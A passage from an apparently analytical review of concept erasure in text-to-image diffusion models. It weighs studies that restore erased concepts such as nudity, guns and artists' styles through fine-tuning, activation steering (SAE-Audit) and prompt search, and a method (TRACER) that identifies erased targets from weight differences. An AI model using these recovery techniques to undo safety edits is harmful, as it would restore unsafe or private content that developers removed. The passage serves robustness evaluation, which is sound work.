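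The results for objects are almost as strong, although pictures of other vehicles might help a model rebuild a car. Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities or objects, but he was the only character the researchers erased. With ESD, concepts return more often when a single edit erases more of them, so the table does not show that characters are harder to bring back.

UCE's erasure hardly changed under further training, but that cannot mean UCE removed its targets, because embeddings and inverted latents recover them easily. Training on other celebrities probably puts little pressure on the model to undo UCE's redirection of an erased name.

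An erased concept can return even when the model is trained on unrelated pictures. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained edited models on four pictures of a dog, which could not have taught them the erased concepts. They used DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a new subject, and then prompted for the erased concept. Averaged over six existing erasure methods, the concept appeared more often by 18 percentage points for nudity, 8 for guns and 5 for Van Gogh's style. The increases for guns and Van Gogh are small enough that chance may explain part of them. With Co-Erasing, a method that learns from images as well as text, nudity rose from 2% to 30%, and the success rate of a prompt search rose from 12% to 77%.

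Li and colleagues argue that the edit is easier to undo when it changes attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) that later training tends to leave alone. Their method keeps 30 of these heads unchanged while it erases the concept. After training on the dog, the model produced guns in 6% of its images, compared with 34% without this protection. But protecting 30 randomly chosen heads worked just as well with ordinary prompts, at 4%, and selecting the heads by their method helped only against a prompt search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee if someone trains the model on pictures of the target.

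### Could a concept return after real removal?

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theoretical result that seems to weaken their own evidence. They analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model in which erasure has fully succeeded, so that the weights for the target's directions, $\mathcal{C}$, are zero. If further training uses directions $\mathcal{S}$, it pushes the erased weights away from zero with a gradient of at least

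$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla L_t\| \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}$$

where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of the gradient in the target's directions, $\alpha_t$ falls as the noise increases, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. If so, a concept could begin to come back in a model that had kept nothing of it.

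The formula supports less than that. Because $\gamma$ depends on the training direction that overlaps least with the target, the bound is zero if even one direction has no overlap. More importantly, a gradient shows that the erased weights start to move, not that they return to their old values. A model could learn many faces from pictures of other people, and the theorem doesn't show that it would recover the particular face that belongs to an erased name. The objection is stronger for objects and unsafe content, which may share more with the training pictures.

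If a concept returns only after training on pictures of it, that is much weaker evidence that it was never removed. In a 2025 study of reversibility, Liu and Zhang used brief training to restore objects erased with ESD and UCE, with high visual fidelity. According to Weng and colleagues, *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that training on a few samples revived erased concepts. If those samples show the target, the model may just be learning it again. DreamBooth can teach a model an unfamiliar dog from four pictures, so a few pictures of a parachute could presumably teach it parachutes. Comparing learning speed would be more useful. If an edited model relearns the target much faster than a similar model learns it for the first time, some of the concept probably survived.

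### How much each probe proves

No study described here tried to bring back an erased relation or combination. Latent inversion would be a poor way to do it, because a starting noise traced from a picture of a dog chasing a man may already determine where the dog and the man appear. Harmless training would be more informative, if the training pictures showed no chasing.

The table ranks the probes by how much they supply, from least to most. The order is partly a matter of judgment, especially in the middle.

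| Probe | What it supplies | What success proves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with extra noise | The target's name | The model can still generate the concept |
| Description or searched prompt | A few words | Almost as much, except for styles whose features the words spell out |
| Training on unrelated pictures | Changed weights, but no picture of the target | Strong evidence of retention for faces, somewhat weaker for targets that resemble the training pictures |
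| Learned embedding | A few hundred numbers fitted to pictures of the target | Good evidence, because the same probe fails on some edited models |
| First steps from the unedited model | A rough layout | The edited model can still fill in the details |
| Classifier guidance | Corrections from a network that recognises the target | Moderate evidence, since the classifier does some of the work |
| Training on pictures of the target | The target itself | Little, unless relearning is faster than first learning |
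| Inpainting | Most of a finished picture | Little, unless researchers judge only the part the model filled in |
| TINA+ | Enough numbers for a whole picture, with a check on their overall size | More than an untrained network could do, but perhaps no more than a model that never learned the concept |
| Standard latent inversion | Enough numbers for a whole picture, unchecked | Almost nothing on its own |

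## Do different kinds of concept leave different traces inside the model?

Researchers with both the original and the edited model can compare their internal activity as well as their images. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce SAE-Audit, a method for finding internal features that respond less to a concept after an edit and testing whether restoring that response brings the concept back.

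The study covered 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4: four objects, four artists' styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity. Each concept was erased with six methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure), giving 78 concept-method pairs. Eleven pairs had too few usable images, mainly because the edit had not suppressed the concept even for ordinary prompts, which left 67 to audit.

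### How SAE-Audit works

The audit uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat in a street and a dog in the same street. Of the five types of scene for each concept, three are used to build the probe, one to choose its strength and one to test it. Shi and colleagues keep only cases in which the original model draws the target and the edited model doesn't.

The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent in its first half and enlarges it in its second. SAE-Audit picks the three of the network's 38 blocks where the original model's activity differs most between the paired prompts. Shi and colleagues ranked the blocks in two ways and ran a full audit with each ranking. The consistency ranking compares the average difference with how much that difference varies from image to image. The size ranking compares the average difference with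 the block's ordinary level of activity.

For each chosen block, they train a sparse autoencoder on the original model only and use it to read both models. For each feature, let $\mu_N$ be the average difference in activity between target and paired prompts in the original model, $s_N$ the variability of that difference, and $\mu_E$ the average difference in the edited model. The feature's score is

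$$V = \frac{|\mu_N|}{s_N}\,(1-R), \qquad R = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\ \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

A high score means the feature responded strongly and reliably to the target before the edit and much less after it. For example, if a feature's response to cats falls from 2 to 0.2, $R$ is 0.1 and the feature keeps 90% of its possible score.

The audit takes the ten highest-scoring features in each block and converts their original responses into one fixed direction $u$ per block. While the edited model draws a new scene, the program adds this direction to the block's activations $h$:

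$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. The program adds the same vector at every location and every denoising step, and leaves the prompt and the weights alone.

A strong push in any direction can change a picture, so Shi and colleagues compare the result with a random-feature control. For this control, they shuffle the same 30 values, assign them to other features and use the same strength. A pair counts as recovered if, compared with the control, detector scores are statistically significantly higher and the share of images in which the detector finds the target is at least 20 percentage points higher.

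### Objects return, most styles don't

The table shows how many pairs SAE-Audit recovered with either ranking, then the percentage of the time the target appeared when blocks were chosen by the size ranking. The dense direction is the average difference between a block's activations on target prompts and on paired prompts, using all activations without selecting features.

| Kind of concept | Pairs recovered | Original model | Sparse direction | Dense direction | Random features |
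|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 100 | 68 | 20 | 4 |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 91 | 66 | 18 | 5 |
| Styles | 5 of 19 | 71 | 24 | 37 | 1 |
| Characters and logos | 9 of 20 | 94 | 17 | 4 | 1 |

SAE-Audit recovered 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity, missing only cats and fire hydrants erased with ESD-u. The only style it recovered was Georges Seurat's, which it recovered for all five methods that had erased him well enough to audit. Among the characters and logos, it recovered Stormtroopers in all four pairs, but Pikachu in only one of six and the logo of the sports brand ASICS in one of five.

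In the audits that used the consistency ranking, adding back features that the edit had weakened restored the target in 22% of images on average, compared with 4% for features that the edit had left alone.

For styles, by contrast, the dense direction did better than the sparse one. Seurat accounts for almost all of the sparse direction's 24% average. Over the 14 pairs for Van Gogh, Monet and the Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, the sparse average is about 4%, and none of those pairs counted as recovered. The dense direction met the 20-point margin on nine of the 14.

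### Are styles spread over more features?

One explanation is that an object depends on a few strong features, while a style consists of many small changes in colour, line and texture. Thirty features would then capture most of what the model represents about a bicycle, but only a small part of Monet's style.

Weaker style tests may also explain part of the gap between styles and objects. Only 71% of the original model's style images passed the detectors, and only 47% of its Monet images did. For Van Gogh, the detector's threshold was so strict that only 15% of images passed even when the sparse direction restored 79% of the score lost to UCE. Weak tests can't easily explain why the dense direction beat the sparse one, because both were tested with the same detectors, scenes and edited models.

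The detectors could still be biased towards the dense direction if they give high scores to brushwork wherever it appears. After ESD-u erased Monet, the dense direction produced images that passed as Monets 88% of the time, nearly twice the original model's rate. A method that only restored the model's original ability should not score so much higher than the original model. Shi and colleagues say that these images have Monet's brushwork but not his composition.

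The recovery of Seurat's style has a similar weakness. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the detector's labels, the sparse direction's success rate fell from 94% to 19% with ESD-x and from 78% to 22% with UCE. Most of the original model's Seurat images kept the Seurat label, so the audit seems to have recovered pointillism in general more than Seurat's own style.

The size of the target in the picture may also matter. The dense direction averages activity over all locations, which suits a style because it affects the whole picture. For an object such as a cat, the average also includes activity from the background. The reversal could therefore come from where a concept appears in the image, even if styles and objects involve equally many features. In the audits with the consistency ranking, the autoencoders also reproduced only about half of the variation in the original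 model's activity on new scenes, so some of a style may lie in the half they missed.

The evidence therefore suggests that it takes more than 30 of these features to represent a style's surface, but it covers only three artists. Repeating the style audits with 100 or 300 features would test this more directly. Shi and colleagues tried larger sets only on cats erased with UCE, where 20 features per block did worse than ten.

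*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) provides some independent support from a newer model, FLUX.1. It traced how the model's features influence one another and broke an artistic style down into several simpler components. This was one of several exploratory case studies, so it shows that a style can have such a structure, but not that styles have it more often than objects do.

### What does a recovery prove?

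The count of 40 recovered pairs out of 67 is probably too high, because it uses the better of two audits for each pair. The consistency ranking alone recovered 22 pairs, and the size ranking alone recovered 37. Shi and colleagues had also seen results on the test scenes before they ran most of the size-ranking audits, and earlier test results had influenced the design. They describe the whole comparison as exploratory.

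They then fixed every setting and tested cats erased with UCE on six new types of scene. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for the random control. This difference of 14.6 points falls short of their 20-point margin. The earlier tests had success rates of 68% and 76%, but the new scenes were harder, since the original model passed in only 21 of 48.

People recognised cats more often than the detector did. Three raters judged 20 images for each condition, and at least two of them recognised a cat in 12 of the audit's images and 2 of the control's. In 10 of the audit's images, the rest of the scene also matched the prompt. This is the best evidence that the method can restore a whole cat, but it covers only one concept and one erasure method. In a small trial on FLUX.1, with a breed of dog as the target, the audit succeeded in 11 of 48 images and the control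 in 8.

In other cases, the detectors counted fragments of an object as the object. With the size ranking, the bicycle direction filled pictures with repeated bicycle frames. All the prompts also asked for a person, but an automatic check found a person in only 1% of the images. Weaker attempts, which did not pass, produced cat fur without a cat, or Pikachu's ears and eyes on a white animal.

The direction also carries information about the target, since it comes from the original model. When Shi and colleagues added an early version of the cat direction to prompts for dogs, cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 of 40 without it. But the direction carries much less information than an inverted latent does. It is the same vector at every location, so it can't specify where the ears go, and the edited network must determine the animal's layout.

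We should expect that for most of the edits. Shi and colleagues applied every method except ESD-u to the cross-attention layers only, so the rest of the network could respond to the restored activity much as before. SAE-Audit recovered 35 of the 54 pairs edited this way, but only 5 of the 13 edited with ESD-u, which does not change those layers. A model that had never learned cats would again be the proper control, but Shi and colleagues did not test one.

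A failed audit is even weaker evidence, because textual inversion brought back 56 of the 67 pairs, including several for Van Gogh and Pikachu on which SAE-Audit had failed. SAE-Audit's rule for choosing features may also be poor. On the new cat scenes, features chosen by SAeUron's rule succeeded in 21 of 48 images, compared with 8 of 48 for SAE-Audit's.

### Where do styles, objects and people sit?

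Shi and colleagues' choice of blocks hints that styles and objects have different locations in the model. This holds for both of their rankings, but the location of styles depends on which ranking is used. With the size ranking, every style audit used the same two blocks in the second half of the U-Net, while most object audits used a block in the middle and the one just after it. With the consistency ranking, every style audit instead included the network's first block, and in those audits both the sparse and the dense direction restored styles in only 2% of images.

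Work on SDXL-Turbo supports the later location for styles. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) draw on an earlier analysis of four of the model's cross-attention blocks, which linked one block to overall composition and a later one to colour and style. They found that features for nudity were most active in the composition block. In preliminary experiments for *ESSI* (2026), features for the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas also worked best in that block. Nudity therefore looks more like an object than a style inside the network, which is consistent with the SAE-Audit results for nudity. The nudity detector identifies particular body parts, which may add to the resemblance.

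In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of concept in three newer models. They measured how strongly the target's words influenced the image in each block, then gave the most influential blocks a neutral prompt. If the target was Batman, those blocks received "a character" and the others still received his name. In FLUX, this removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. A name like "Batman" seems to influence the image through a few blocks, and the word for an animal through more of the network.

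Some artists' styles were spread across many more blocks than others. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles, but Picasso's took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found that a single cross-attention layer could control style in Open-Journey, a model related to Stable Diffusion. In Stable Diffusion 3, changing the style of lettering takes at least seven of 24 layers and also alters the background, according to *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025).

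These results are consistent with the idea that styles require many features, because a single block can contain thousands of them. They also show where a name affects the image, which may not be where the model stores what the name stands for. If a block never receives the word "Batman", it can't use anything it has learned about him, and neither can later blocks that depend on its output.

Earlier research traced visual attributes to the first block of CLIP's text encoder, and Lee and colleagues tested whether editing only that block would erase nudity. The edit reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. A stronger edit reduced the share to 0.75% and the score to 0.187. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or object because it depends on cues such as posture and how much skin is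 visible. In their own method, they therefore choose edits to the first block based on how those edits affect the encoder's final output.

Relations seem to take shape later in the text encoder than the things they relate. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generated pictures from the encoder's intermediate layers and found that the early ones often behave like a "bag of concepts", while relations appear only in later layers. An edit based on the early layers would probably affect the dog and the man before the chase. None of the audits described here looked for the internal features of an erased relation.

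### Can the weights reveal what was erased?

An edit can also leave a trace in the weights that reveals its target. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that someone has both the original and the edited weights but does not know which concepts the developer erased, how many, or with which method. Their program, TRACER, identifies the targets without generating any images.

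TRACER subtracts the original weights from the edited ones and asks which inputs the difference affects most. For a weight matrix that changes by $\Delta W$, the share of the change that lies along a word's vector $x$, scaled to length 1, is

$$\frac{x^{\top}\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W\,x}{\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W)}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The small UCE example from earlier shows why this works. There, "Van Gogh" was $(1, 0)$, "art" was $(0, 1)$ and "Munch" was $(0.6, 0.8)$. When the edit protected only "art", the share is 100% for "Van Gogh", 36% for "Munch" and 0% for "art". When the edit protected "Munch" as well, the shares are 92%, 12% and 8%. The target stands out either way, and protecting its neighbour makes it stand out more.

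The full program combines the changes from many matrices and reduces the influence of directions that most words share. It selects the word that explains the most, then the word that explains the most of what is left, and stops when no candidate clearly stands out.

Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 12 erasure methods and up to 20 targets at once. They counted a result as correct only if TRACER identified every erased concept and no others. Accuracy was 100% for objects in all but two settings, where it was 94%, and 100% for styles in all but one, where it was 92%. Results on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 were almost the same. Comparing pictures from the models before and after erasure worked much less well, even when the number of targets was given. With ESD, it found the target 82% of the time when there was one, but only 16% of the targets when there were five.

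Styles and objects thus leave equally readable traces in the weights, although SAE-Audit restored them so differently. TRACER detects which inputs an edit targeted, and a painter's name is as specific an input as "church". Its success doesn't show whether the edit removed the concept, since an edit that only redirects a name would leave the same kind of trace.

For named people, this could defeat part of the purpose of erasure. If a developer erases private individuals and then publishes the weights, those weights might reveal who was erased. Deng and colleagues raise this concern but left faces out of their tests because the edits they tried also damaged other content. That is surprising, since MACE, one of the methods they tried, erased 100 celebrities in Sun and colleagues' tests and preserved most of the others. Relations are also untested. TRACER's extension for longer phrases handles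 only up to three words, too few for "the dog chases the man".
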